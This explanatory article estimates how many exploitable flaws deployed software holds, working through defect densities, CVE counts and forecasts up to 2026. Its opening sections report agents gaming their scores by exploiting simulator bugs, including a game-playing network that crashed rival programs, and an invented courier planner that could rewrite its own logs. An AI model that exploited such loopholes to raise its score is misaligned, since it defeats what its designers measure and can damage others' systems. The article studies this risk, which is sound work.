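# Software flaw density and automated bug-finding yields as a measure of real-world loopholes

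## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Software flaw density is the number of mistakes in a program divided by its length, usually quoted per thousand lines of code. A bug-finding yield is the number of mistakes that a given method finds with a given amount of effort. Engineers use both figures mainly to judge the quality of code and testing. The figures are also relevant to AI safety, because agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator have often earned their best scores by exploiting errors in the simulator. Whether something similar could happen outside a simulator depends partly on how many exploitable errors there are in the software that banks, hospitals and road networks run on.

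### Agents and simulator bugs

Many of the classic cases come from digital evolution, a family of search methods that generate many candidate designs, score each one in a simulation and breed the next batch from the best scorers. In 1997 Robert Feldt applied it to the gear that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and a controller sets the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected that evolving the controller would take many generations. Nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, and since he could find nothing wrong with the evolutionary algorithm, he began to suspect the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the controllers produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. Zero force meant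 no stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, so the controllers earned a perfect score.

Karl Sims had similar trouble in 1994 with his virtual creatures, which were made of connected blocks. His simulator calculated motion with a simple method that worked badly at high speeds, so creatures that twitched small body parts very fast gained free energy and shot through the water. When he selected for jumping, some creatures knocked two corners of their own bodies together, triggering an error in the collision code that threw them into the air. Nick Cheney's simulated soft robots even changed shape to exploit a flaw. To save computing time, the simulator used coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, sank slightly into the ground between steps, and vibrated along the floor, propelled by the force the simulator used to push them back out.

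The Atari game Q\*bert was a commercial product that people had played for decades, so its loophole is harder to put down to careless code or to shortcuts that nobody expected to come under pressure. A team at the University of Freiburg ran a simple evolutionary algorithm on the game, and the agent found a sequence of moves that finishes the first level without the game going on to the second. The platforms blink, and the agent keeps scoring points as it wanders about. This raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers did not know of the bug, though they had worked on a different version.

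Anecdotes like these cannot show how often agents exploit bugs. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions to a call on mailing lists. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add another 26 in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel that includes newer kinds of machine learning. Nobody collected the runs in which an agent encountered no bug or did not exploit one, so the rate cannot be calculated, even for simulators. There is even less evidence for deployed software. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) answers the objection that the real world has no simulator bugs by saying that the designers of a traffic-routing agent might just as wrongly assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, but that traffic system is hypothetical. How far the analogy holds is a separate question, and it has force only if deployed software contains an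 appreciable number of flaws, which one can try to count.

### Bug, vulnerability, exploit, loophole

A bug, also called a defect or flaw, is a mistake in a program that makes it behave in a way its makers did not intend. *Bugs Framework (BF)* (Bojanova, 2024), published by the US standards institute NIST, includes defects in the specification as well as in the code, so a program that correctly carries out the wrong encryption method has a bug.

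The word "intend" in the definition is hard to make precise. Dullien argues in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* that defining a flaw requires saying what a flawless version of the program would have been. He therefore imagines an abstract machine that does exactly what the developer meant, with a definite set of states, and treats the real program as an imitation of it. He calls a state of the computer weird if it matches no state of the intended machine and is not a normal step between two intended states. In practice, the intended machine usually exists only as an incomplete idea in people's heads.

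People can disagree about whether something is a bug. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. A seeker would drag a box next to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" on it to the edge of the hiders' fort. Dharna and colleagues class this as a bug in the physics simulator. But the trick works because the environment lets agents apply a force to themselves even when they are not on the ground, and one could as easily call that a simplification whose consequences nobody had thought through.

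A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone break a security rule, for example by reading, changing or stopping something they should not. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which manages the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, defines the term similarly. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a vulnerability has to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and behaviour with no security impact should not count as one.

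A bug can be several steps away from a vulnerability. Bojanova describes a vulnerability as a causal chain in which each error leads to the next, as in a pattern known as BadAlloc. First, a program fails to check the size of a memory request, and an oversized number makes a calculation roll over to a small result. The program then reserves too little memory, and later data spills past the end of it, which at worst lets an outsider run their own code on the device. The same arithmetic error ruined Feldt's experiment, so at least one kind of simulator bug also occurs in deployed software. Investigators found BadAlloc in operating systems for embedded devices, standard C libraries and development kits for internet-connected devices, with some instances dating from the early 1990s.

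An exploit is a working input or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve a specific effect. In Dullien's account, a vulnerability is a way into a weird state, one the program was never intended to reach. The program keeps processing input in that state, so each further input acts as an instruction to a machine that nobody designed. An exploit is a series of these instructions that ends up breaking a security rule, and a single vulnerability probably allows infinitely many exploits.

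A loophole is any unintended feature of a system that lets an agent meet its measured goal in a way the designers did not want. It need not involve a bug. Sims at first scored his walking creatures on their average speed over the ground, and got tall, rigid ones that simply fell over. The fault was in the score, since the simulated gravity worked properly. Bruce Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021) gives two examples from tax law. A typo in the US tax act of 2017 classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families received unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. That bug was not a loophole, because no one could use it to pay less. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", by which companies moved profits to low-tax countries through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries, was a loophole that arose from the way several countries' laws interact, and it saved those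 companies a great deal of tax.

An invented example shows how the four terms overlap. A courier firm uses a program to log its deliveries. Each driver's handset sends the program a parcel number and the number of minutes the delivery took. The program stores the minutes, calculates the daily average, and runs a web page where customers can look up their parcels. A planning agent chooses the routes, and the firm gives it a better score when the daily average is lower.

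| What the program does | Bug? | Vulnerability? | Loophole for the planner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspells "Wednesday" at the top of the report | Yes | No | No |
| Stores minutes in a space that holds only 0 to 255, so that 256 becomes 0 | Yes | No | Yes: a late van does best to arrive at minute 256 |
| Shows any parcel's address to anyone who enters its number | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accepts corrections to the log without checking who sends them | Yes | Yes | Yes: the planner can rewrite the times |
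| Leaves cancelled deliveries out of the average, as the firm asked | No | No | Yes: the planner can cancel the slow ones |

A script that collects strangers' addresses from the lookup page would be an exploit, but it would be useless to the planner because the planner's score does not depend on addresses. A message that rewrites the log is an exploit that is useful to the planner.

Something close to that last case has happened on a small scale. For a class at the University of Texas in 1997, students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move very far away. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. Lehman and colleagues tell this as a funny story, but it is also an example of an agent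 stopping other people's software because that raised its score.

### From lines of code to a usable flaw

Several steps separate the size of a program from the number of flaws in it that an agent could use. Some lines of code contain bugs, and some of the bugs are vulnerabilities. Some of the vulnerabilities are reachable, meaning that an outsider's input can trigger them in the software as people actually run it. (If the courier firm switches off its lookup page, the hole stays in the code but nobody can get at it.) For some of the reachable ones, somebody can build a working exploit. Some of those exploits do a thing that serves the agent's goal. As arithmetic:

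U = L × b × v × r × e × g

Here U is the number of usable flaws, L the lines of code and b the bugs per line; v, r, e and g are the fractions that survive each later step (vulnerable, reachable, exploitable, useful for the goal). The formula is more bookkeeping than theory, but it shows how errors carry through. A tenfold error in any one term produces a tenfold error in U, however accurate the other terms are.

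The chain also misses some loopholes. The courier firm's 255-minute bug goes straight from "bug" to "useful for the goal" without being a vulnerability, and the rule about cancelled deliveries never enters the chain, so U covers only the loopholes that arise from a security flaw. The units also don't convert one-to-one between steps. Several catalogued vulnerabilities can share one underlying bug, as Bojanova notes, and occasionally an exploit needs several vulnerabilities to do any harm.

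### What the measures observe

Nobody observes U directly. Researchers have three kinds of figure to work with, and each looks at a different link.

Defect density is the number of recorded bugs divided by the length of the code, so it is evidence about b. Vulnerability density is the same measure for vulnerabilities, so it combines b and v.

Published counts are the yearly totals of new CVE records. They cover only publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, whether or not an outsider can reach them in a particular installation. The totals also depend on counting rules. For instance, if one overflow happens only because of another, the CVE Program tells the organisations that issue records to count the two as one vulnerability.

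Yields come from deliberate searches, either by fuzzing (running a program on a large number of generated inputs and watching for crashes) or by AI models that read and test code. Feldt's mishap led him to propose evolution as a way to search for bugs deliberately. Of these measures, a yield is the closest to what a searching agent would find, but it may still consist largely of crashes that no outsider could cause or profit from.

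All of these figures count flaws that somebody found, but an agent looking for a loophole can draw on every flaw that exists, found or not. The number of flaws in a piece of software at a given moment is a stock, and the number that people find in a year, or in a thousand hours of searching, is a rate. In the simplest case, finds per week equal the stock multiplied by the chance that a week's search turns up any given flaw. If the finds double, there may be twice as many flaws, twice as many people looking, or a better tool, and we can't tell which from the count alone. A found flaw stays in the stock until someone fixes it and the fix reaches the copies that people run, and meanwhile programmers keep adding new code with new flaws.

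The chance of finding a flaw depends on who or what is searching, as well as how hard. Dharna and colleagues observe that human players respect limits that come from common sense, while an agent is bound only by what the program enforces. As far as Q\*bert's developers knew, no human player found its scoring bug in decades of play. A program with no information about how people normally play found it by trying moves and keeping the ones that scored.

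## Defects per thousand lines of code

Defect density is the number of known defects divided by thousands of lines of code (KLOC). *A Longitudinal Study of Static Analysis Warning Evolution* (2019) quotes a textbook that calls it the "de facto standard measure of software quality". The calculation is simple, but people differ over what counts as a line, what counts as a defect and when to stop counting, and published densities range from below 0.1 to above 200.

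### How people compute it

Coverity, a company whose tool searches source code for errors without running it (static analysis), excludes comments and blank lines in its *Scan Report on Open Source Software* because they do not affect what the program does. The longitudinal study counts logical lines, which are closer to statements than to rows of text. Two careful teams can therefore get different densities from the same file. Lines are also a poor measure of some kinds of work. A team that deletes a thousand lines of unused code but leaves every bug in place increases its defect density. For this reason, *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), a study of 19 developers who spend much of their time changing and removing code, divides defects by tasks and by working hours instead of lines.

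There is even less agreement on what to count as a defect. Coverity counts whatever its tool reports, while the longitudinal study counts the bug reports that people open in a year. In his lecture slides *Defects Density*, Bugayenko divides the number of all GitHub issues for each of six of his own open-source projects by the project's size. He gets 40 to 227 issues per KLOC, the highest from a style sheet of about a thousand lines. GitHub issues include requests and questions as well as bugs, so these figures aren't comparable to Coverity's.

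When defects are counted can matter more than either of these choices. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) describes an industrial project of 22,444 lines. In-house testers found 110 defects, or 4.90 per KLOC, and users reported two after release, or 0.089 per KLOC. Counting only the defects reported after release therefore lowers the density by a factor of 55. According to Jones (2021), in *Software Quality Metrics*, many companies start recording defects only when testing begins, so they miss or under-report errors in the requirements and the design.

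Defect density also depends on whether defects are added up over a program's whole life. *Quality of Open Source Systems from Product Metrics Perspective* (2015) describes a survey that divided the defects of all releases by the size of the latest one, because code changes too much to match each defect to its version. By this definition, if a program stays the same size and users report 100 bugs a year, its density rises every year, even if the developers fix every bug and the program may be getting better.

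### Where the usual figures come from

The most quoted figure is 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of code (KLOC) in delivered software, from the 2004 edition of Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete*. McConnell presents it as average industry experience, so it is an informed summary that can't be checked against a single sample of programs. He adds that projects with a tenth as many errors are rare, and that those with ten times as many tend to go unreported, probably because nobody finishes them. A blog post, *Bugs per lines of code* (2007), quotes the same book as giving 15 to 50, apparently from the first edition of 1993. Both versions also repeat a figure for Microsoft of 10 to 20 defects per KLOC during in-house testing and 0.5 in released products, which the post credits to a source from 1992.

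Other high figures have a similar range but a different meaning. Cobb and Mills wrote in 1990, as quoted by Bugayenko, that 20 to 60 fixes per KLOC was not unusual in normal development. That figure counts bugs programmers had removed, not bugs still in the code. Dan Geer, a security researcher, cites an "old rule of thumb" of 25 to 50 flaws per KLOC without saying whose it was. Many of the field's averages come from Capers Jones, a consultant, and DevelopSense, a software-testing site, examined a set he presented in 2002. In his slides, he gave defects per function point (a measure of what software does, used in place of lines) but did not explain how he got from his categories of error to the numbers.

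Coverity's figures come from scans of actual code. The company began scanning open-source projects in 2006, initially with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. That year it found about one defect per 3,333 lines, or 0.30 per KLOC, and a later round found about 0.25, according to techpartner.news's *Coverity says open source is getting better*. Coverity then introduced a new analysis engine designed to find more defects in any code. Silicon UK's *Open Source Code Is As Good As Proprietary, Says Coverity* gives the 2011 results as 0.45 for open-source code and 0.64 for proprietary code. The 2012 averages were 0.69 for open-source and 0.68 for proprietary code, according to Linux Today's *Analyzing 450 Million Lines of Software Code* (2013). The tool had improved and the set of projects had changed, so the rise in the open-source figure from 0.25 to 0.69 probably doesn't mean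 that programmers had become more careless.

The 2014 round was much larger. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015), published after Synopsys bought Coverity, gives 0.61 defects per thousand lines for 2,650 open-source projects totaling 500 million lines, and 0.76 for 8,776 commercial projects totaling 9.1 billion. But open-source Java projects had more flaws from the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most critical security flaws in web applications, with 8.61 per 100,000 lines compared with 0.56 in commercial Java projects. That comparison covers only 84 and 86 projects, respectively, all of which had at least one such flaw.

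These are counts of alarms from one tool. When open-source developers checked the alarms for the 2008 report, an average of 13.2% turned out to be false, according to TechWeb's *Open Source Quality Improving, But Development Assumptions Need Revising*. The tool must also miss many real bugs, since it detects only the error patterns its makers have programmed into it.

The benchmark usually cited with Coverity's figures, 1.0 defects per thousand lines of code, is poorly supported. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Report Finds Open Source Software Quality Outpaces Proprietary Code* (2014) calls it the "accepted industry standard" for good software, whereas Silicon UK had earlier described it as the average density measured in commercial code. Coverity's own scans of proprietary code in 2011, 2012 and 2014 all found densities well below 1.0.

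Very low figures circulate for safety-critical software. A Hofstra University lecture slide lists 25 bugs per KLOC for standard software, 2 for good software, and fewer than 0.1 for the Space Shuttle, all without sources. The Shuttle figure may be right, but the 22,444-line industrial project also had a rate below 0.1 after release, based on two bug reports, so a low figure alone does not show that software is safe enough for flight.

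Formally verified code has been mathematically proved to match its specification, so the number of departures from the specification should be zero for whatever the proof covers, and a density per KLOC adds little. The specification can still be wrong. Spring (2023) points out in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that software without implementation flaws may still do the wrong thing, particularly in a setting its designers did not consider.

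### Size, age and language

Bugs are spread unevenly through code, which an average density does not show. O'Reilly's *Typical Errors*, an extract from McConnell's book, gives the example of IBM's IMS database system, where a quality programme identified 31 of the 425 classes (units of code) as error-prone. IBM repaired or completely rebuilt them.

Small modules tend to have higher defect densities than large ones. Basili and Perricone were surprised to find this in 1984, since the larger modules in their data were also more complex. Koru and colleagues later found that larger classes in four products, including Mozilla and Eclipse, had more defects, but fewer in proportion to their size. Bugayenko, who collects these results, also quotes a 2016 warning by Yamashita and colleagues that splitting Java code into smaller files may be counterproductive.

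Part of the effect could be arithmetic. Suppose every file has one bug in the way it connects to the rest of the program, plus two bugs per thousand lines. A 100-line file would then have 12 bugs per KLOC and a 2,000-line file 2.5, even if the programmers were equally careful with both. If so, merging files would reduce the number of bugs only by removing connections.

A whole system's size may also affect its flaw density. *A Bayesian Network Approach to Assess and Predict Software Quality* (2016) predicted 0.006 vulnerabilities per KLOC for the web server Apache Tomcat. The observed figure was 0.07, nearly twelve times as high, even after the researchers left out the less serious vulnerabilities. They suspected that vulnerability density depends so strongly on a system's size or type that it may not be a suitable measure.

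Older code generally has fewer flaws left in it. Google (2024) reports that vulnerabilities in Android decay exponentially and that most of them are in new or recently changed code. Reused code has some of the same advantage. In a large Ericsson system, Mohagheghi and colleagues found lower defect densities in reused components than in new ones, although a larger share of the defects in reused components was of the highest severity.

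Comparisons between languages need care because a line does more in some languages than in others. If one language does the same job in half the lines, the same number of bugs gives twice the density. Phipps found two to three times as many defects per line in C++ programs as in Java programs. Google more recently compared C and C++ with Rust and found a far bigger difference.

### Android's C, C++ and Rust

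C and C++ let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and many serious vulnerabilities come from such errors. Rust is a newer language whose compiler rejects most of them. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android code written in these languages. The historical density for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million lines. Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 per million for Rust, based on one potential vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines. The two figures differ by a factor of 5,000, and he claims a reduction of more than 1,000 times.

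The one Rust case was a near-miss in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library that could write past the end of a block of memory. The Android team found and fixed the bug before it reached a public release. Android's default memory allocator also puts guard pages around large blocks, which would have turned the overflow into a crash that no attacker could exploit. If Vander Stoep had counted only flaws that reached users, Rust's density would have been zero.

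A rate based on one event is very uncertain, but the gap is much larger than the uncertainty. If such flaws turn up at random, one event in 5 million lines is compatible with true rates from about 0.005 to 1.1 per MLOC (95% interval). Even at 1.1, the C and C++ density would be about 900 times higher.

The age of the code is a more serious difficulty. Android had very little Rust before 2023, so most of those 5 million lines were under three years old. Google says new code has the most vulnerabilities, which makes the low Rust figure more impressive, but people had also had less time to find the flaws. If the time a flaw takes to surface is exponentially distributed, as Google believes, and averages four years, then only 1 − e^(−1/4), or about 22%, of the flaws in one-year-old code would have been found. The true Rust density would then be about 0.9 per MLOC, which still leaves a factor of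 roughly 1,100.

In December 2025 the Linux kernel got its first CVE record for Rust code, in the rewritten Binder driver, which handles communication between parts of Android. It's FOSS explains in *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* that two pieces of code could alter the same list at the same time, causing a crash. If the driver belonged in Vander Stoep's count, this flaw would roughly double his estimate. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer who posts as gregkh (2025), noted that 159 other kernel CVEs came out the same day for C code. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the kernel contains far more C than Rust.

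In November 2026, *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) described memory-safety bugs that Microsoft researchers had used AI agents to find in Rust's core and standard libraries. Some can be triggered from "safe" Rust, the part of the language that is supposed to prevent such errors. Nearly every Rust program, including Android's, relies on these libraries. The 0.2 figure predates that search.

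Still, the Android data provide good evidence that the advantage is real. About 4% of Android's Rust, or around 200,000 lines, is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do some things the compiler cannot check. If these lines had as many vulnerabilities per line as C and C++, we would expect about 200, but the team had found one potential case in all its Rust.

However, the comparison covers only memory-safety flaws, which made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025. The courier firm's log that accepts corrections from anyone would still do so after a rewrite in Rust. How often developers have to withdraw a change may be a better guide to mistakes in general. For medium and large changes, Vander Stoep puts that rate about four times lower in Rust than in C++, which is a useful improvement but far less than a thousandfold one.

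### From bugs to vulnerabilities

Most defect densities count all bugs, so anyone interested in security has to estimate what share are vulnerabilities. Geer does this in "Curves of Error", a 2019 column for USENIX. He takes 40 flaws per KLOC from the old rule of thumb and 0.1 vulnerabilities per KLOC from Chris Wysopal, who told him this was the rate at Veracode, a company that tests software for security flaws. These rates imply that 0.25% of flaws are vulnerabilities (0.1 / 40 = 0.0025). Geer rounds this up to 1% to be on the safe side, which multiplies every later result by four.

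Geer's two numbers come from different software and different ways of finding flaws, and a ratio of such numbers can be badly wrong. For example, Android's figure of 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per MLOC equals 1 per KLOC, while Coverity's average for defects of all kinds in open-source code is 0.61 per KLOC. Dividing the first by the second, as in Geer's method, would make 164% of bugs vulnerabilities, which is impossible.

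It is better to take defect and vulnerability counts from the same system. Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray did this for five versions of Windows and two of Red Hat Linux in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems* (2005). The share of defects that were vulnerabilities ranged from 0.08% in Windows XP to 5.63% in Red Hat Linux 6.2. Earlier, Ross Anderson had assumed a share of 1% and Gary McGraw 5%. The paper concludes that the share is often between 1% and 5%, but only three of the seven systems fall within that range.

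The defect counts are the least reliable part of the data. The Windows XP count came from a web article about a test version, with "Only 106,500 Bugs" in its title, and the released version presumably had fewer. The Red Hat count came from public records. Across the seven systems, known vulnerabilities ranged from 0.0022 to 0.0112 per thousand lines of code, a factor of five, while known defects varied by a factor of more than twenty. Most of the variation in the ratio between the two therefore probably reflects how people recorded defects.

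Some security researchers reject the idea that a small, fixed share of bugs are vulnerabilities. Geer describes two schools, one of which treats every bug as a vulnerability until someone proves otherwise. He follows the other for his estimate, but admits that this may not be the cautious choice. The stricter view is reasonable because, in Dullien's terms, a bug that puts a program into an unintended state may give an attacker a machine to work with, and proving that no sequence of inputs can then do harm is much harder than reporting the bug. But some bugs, such as a misspelled weekday in a report heading, give nobody access to anything, and developers who treat all bugs as equally urgent will get to the dangerous ones later.

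Spring goes further and argues that such density questions are not well formed, because there are always more vulnerabilities to find in any modern deployed software. If that is right, a count of vulnerabilities never reaches a final value to divide by the lines of code. A separate difficulty is that, under Spring's definition, whether something is a vulnerability depends on the security policy in force, and policies differ between organisations and change over time. For example, some servers that look up internet addresses are meant to answer anyone, while others should answer only their own network. Answering everyone is therefore correct on one machine and a vulnerability on another, and which it is cannot be determined from a count of flaws per line of code. The difficulty is smaller when people broadly agree on the policy, as Spring says they do in many cases, including that of a program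 that leaks its secret keys.

### A system of ten million lines

A system with 10 million lines of code (10,000 KLOC) would contain 5,000 bugs at the old Microsoft figure of 0.5 per KLOC, and 400,000 at Geer's figure of 40. The table applies a low and a high value for the share of bugs that are vulnerabilities to these counts, then adds some densities that researchers measured directly.

| Basis of the estimate | Vulnerabilities per KLOC | Vulnerabilities in 10 million lines |
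|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bugs per KLOC, 0.25% of them vulnerabilities | 0.00125 | 12 or 13 |
| 40 bugs per KLOC, 0.25% of them vulnerabilities | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 40 bugs per KLOC, 5% of them vulnerabilities | 2 | 20,000 |
| Windows XP, known by January 2005 | 0.0022 | 22 |
| Windows NT 4.0, known by January 2005 | 0.0112 | 112 |
| Android C and C++, memory safety only | 1 | 10,000 |
| Android Rust, memory safety only | 0.0002 | 2 |

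The figures in the first three rows span a factor of 1,600, and the top figure would be 400,000 if every bug counted as a vulnerability until proved harmless. Multiplying the extremes exaggerates the range because density and share are not independent. Red Hat's share of around 5% goes with a very low count of ordinary bugs, about 0.12 per KLOC, so applying it to 40 bugs per KLOC mixes two incompatible ways of counting. But the direct measurements don't narrow the range much, since they run from 22 to 10,000 even without Rust.

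This covers only the first three terms in the chain from lines of code to usable flaws. An agent that needs one way in may do as well with a thousand vulnerabilities as with twenty thousand. If there are only a dozen, the later terms matter a great deal, because quite possibly an outsider could not reach any of them.

### Known flaws and past search

Part of this range comes from real differences between programs, and part from how hard people looked for defects. In a 1988 guide quoted by Bugayenko, the standards body IEEE warned that a low defect density may mean a good product or a bad inspection process, and advised engineers to examine the inspection before crediting the product. The defect density Coverity measured in open-source code rose when its tool improved.

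Alhazmi and colleagues make the distinction explicit for vulnerabilities. They split the true density into a known part and a residual part:

V(true) = V(known) + V(residual)

A flaw density calculated from a catalogue counts only the known flaws. Undiscovered flaws also contribute to the risk of future attacks, and although nobody can observe them directly, statisticians have ways of estimating them. Llansó and McNeil tried to estimate the unknown share for software the size of an operating system, and they advise caution about any risk assessment that relies on listing known vulnerabilities.

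The number of known vulnerabilities in a program can rise a lot after release, as it did for Windows XP. In January 2005, XP had 88 known vulnerabilities in 40 million lines of code, the lowest density of the five Windows versions. Because XP was the newest of the five, Alhazmi and colleagues did not take this as a sign of quality and expected the count to rise as people kept looking. By mid-2006 it had reached 173 (Colorado State University, 2006), which brought XP's density close to that of the older versions. Most of the 85 vulnerabilities added to the count had probably been in the code all along, though updates may have introduced a few.

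## Yearly counts of published vulnerabilities

Like the list of known flaws in Windows XP, the whole public catalogue of vulnerabilities has grown quickly. It gained 47,801 records in 2025 and 106,057 in the first eleven months of 2026. Knowing how a flaw gets into the catalogue helps to tell whether software got worse or people found and filed more flaws.

### From report to record

Suppose a small company sells the courier firm's delivery-log program to other couriers, and a researcher discovers that it accepts corrections from anyone. The flaw gets a CVE number only if somebody asks for one. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the numbers, and many of them are software makers covering their own products. If this company isn't a CNA, the request can go to a CNA of last resort, which handles what no other CNA covers. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs one of these, prefers the maker to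 ask, but accepts a request from the discoverer if the maker refuses or can't be contacted, provided the claim is new and valid.

A CVE number is assigned before its record is published. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury, 2020) found a median gap of 51 days. A quarter of records took more than 160 days, and the slowest took about 17 years. The year in a CVE number is the year of assignment, so a flaw numbered in 2025 may not be published until 2026, and yearly totals depend on which date is used. Sometimes a company's security notice quotes a number whose record is still missing, and MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* asks readers to report such cases.

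The published record describes the flaw and links to public information about it. The CNA can also include a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on factors such as how complex the attack is and what privileges the attacker needs, so a flaw that lets anyone rewrite a log scores higher than one that lets only an administrator do so. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or above are rated critical. A software maker that is also a CNA scores the flaws in its own products.

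The record then goes into the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST. Until April 2026 NIST tried to analyse every record and add its own severity score and a list of affected products. It processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog that dated from early 2024. NIST therefore announced that it would do this work only for selected records (NIST, 2026). It gives priority to flaws that attackers have already exploited and, MeriTalk reports, to flaws in software that the federal government uses or that federal policy designates as critical. It no longer routinely adds its own score if the CNA has given one. NIST would probably label the courier log "lowest priority", and would then analyse it only if a user asked. By August NIST was seeking public comments on how to modernise the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public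 Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

If the company thinks the researcher is wrong, it can file a dispute. MITRE says this happens more often after publication than before. The CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags* distinguishes a "disputed" tag from the "rejected" state. A disputed record can stay in the published catalogue indefinitely and still count toward the total.

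### The totals since 2020

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a dataset of all CVE records published since 2020, sorted by publication date. Adding up the monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, as updated on 5 December 2026, gives these totals:

| Year | CVE records published | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 | |
| 2021 | 19,862 | +39% |
| 2022 | 24,647 | +24% |
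| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, January to November | 106,057 | +150% on the same months of 2025 |

Most of the jump came in the second half of 2026. September, October and November together had 49,146 records, more than all of 2025. The severity columns in the next table give the share of each month's 2026 records scored high or critical, and the share scored critical.

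| Month | Records, 2025 | Records, 2026 | High or critical, 2026 | Critical, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 47.6% | 9.8% |
| February | 3,671 | 4,417 | 43.1% | 9.4% |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 | 49.4% | 10.5% |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| May | 3,977 | 6,824 | 47.6% | 9.9% |
| June | 3,672 | 7,815 | 52.8% | 11.9% |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | 55.6% | 13.5% |
| August | 3,498 | 12,252 | 57.5% | 14.8% |
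| September | 4,312 | 14,922 | 51.9% | 10.4% |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 | 50.0% | 9.5% |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 | 46.4% | 8.4% |

November 2026 had 5.7 times as many records as November 2025. This slightly overstates the growth, because November 2025 was the lowest month of its year. November 2026 had 4.3 times as many records as the average month of 2025 (3,983). The count rose only 1.3% from October to November 2026, after six months of rises between 14% and 26%. It is too early to tell whether the count has levelled off or November was just a slow month.

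Other counts differ from Epoch AI's, but not by enough to change the overall pattern. For 2025, FIRST (the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams) counted 49,972 vulnerabilities, and the security company Trend Micro (2026) reported 48,185. For July 2026, Poleg's *Software vulnerabilities published per month* gives 9,919 from the NVD, compared with Epoch AI's 9,756. The largest gap is with Google's threat researchers, who counted 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August, as reported by Greig (2026) in *Google*. Their count about doubled over that period, while Epoch AI's nearly tripled.

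Monthly figures have the added weakness of timestamp errors. In November 2026 MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its recent records had wrong publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). These errors can move some records between neighbouring months, but they can't have produced a fourfold rise, because MITRE issued only about 6% of all records in the first four months of the year.

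### Severity during 2026

In 2025, 41% of all records had a high or critical score. The share was higher in every month of 2026, reaching 57.5% in August and falling to 46.4% in November. The number of high or critical records did not fall. There were 7,995 in November 2026, compared with 1,245 a year earlier.

The number of critical records alone fell from 1,814 in August to 1,439 in November, while the monthly total grew by 41%. Searchers may have gone after the worst flaws first, or CNAs that score differently may have published more of the records in the autumn. The monthly figures aren't enough to separate these explanations. Records without a score don't explain the pattern, because leaving them out raises the share to 60.9% in August and 50.8% in November, but the share still rises and then falls.

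Trend Micro writes that the share of vulnerabilities rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown. That doesn't match Epoch AI's series, where the share was 8.3% for 2025 and 8.4% in November 2026, with a peak in between. The two may use different periods or different scores. Epoch AI uses the CNA's score where there is one and a third party's where there isn't. Comparisons with earlier years are even less reliable, because 61% of the records from June 2022 have no score.

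### What forecasters expected

In February 2026, FIRST forecast a median of 59,427 CVE records for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). The upper end is about twice as far from the median as the lower end. Leverett, who leads the forecasting team, explains that the number was more likely to rise than to fall (Computer Weekly, *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year*, 2026). The team had reason to set a high upper limit, because the 2025 total fell 28 records short of 50,000, the top of that year's forecast range.

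In the spring of 2026, Gamblin (2026, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*) retrained a model on data up to the end of April and forecast 65,632 CVEs for the year. FIRST then raised its forecast to about 66,000 (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*).

Both reports state that records were running 46% ahead of the February forecast, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) repeats the figure. It is misleading because Gamblin compared the 20,293 records published by the end of April with 13,873 from a monthly model whose total for the year, 43,757, would have been a drop from 2025. FIRST's published median forecast for the year was 59,427. A third of that is 19,809, so the count at the end of April was only about 2% ahead of that pace.

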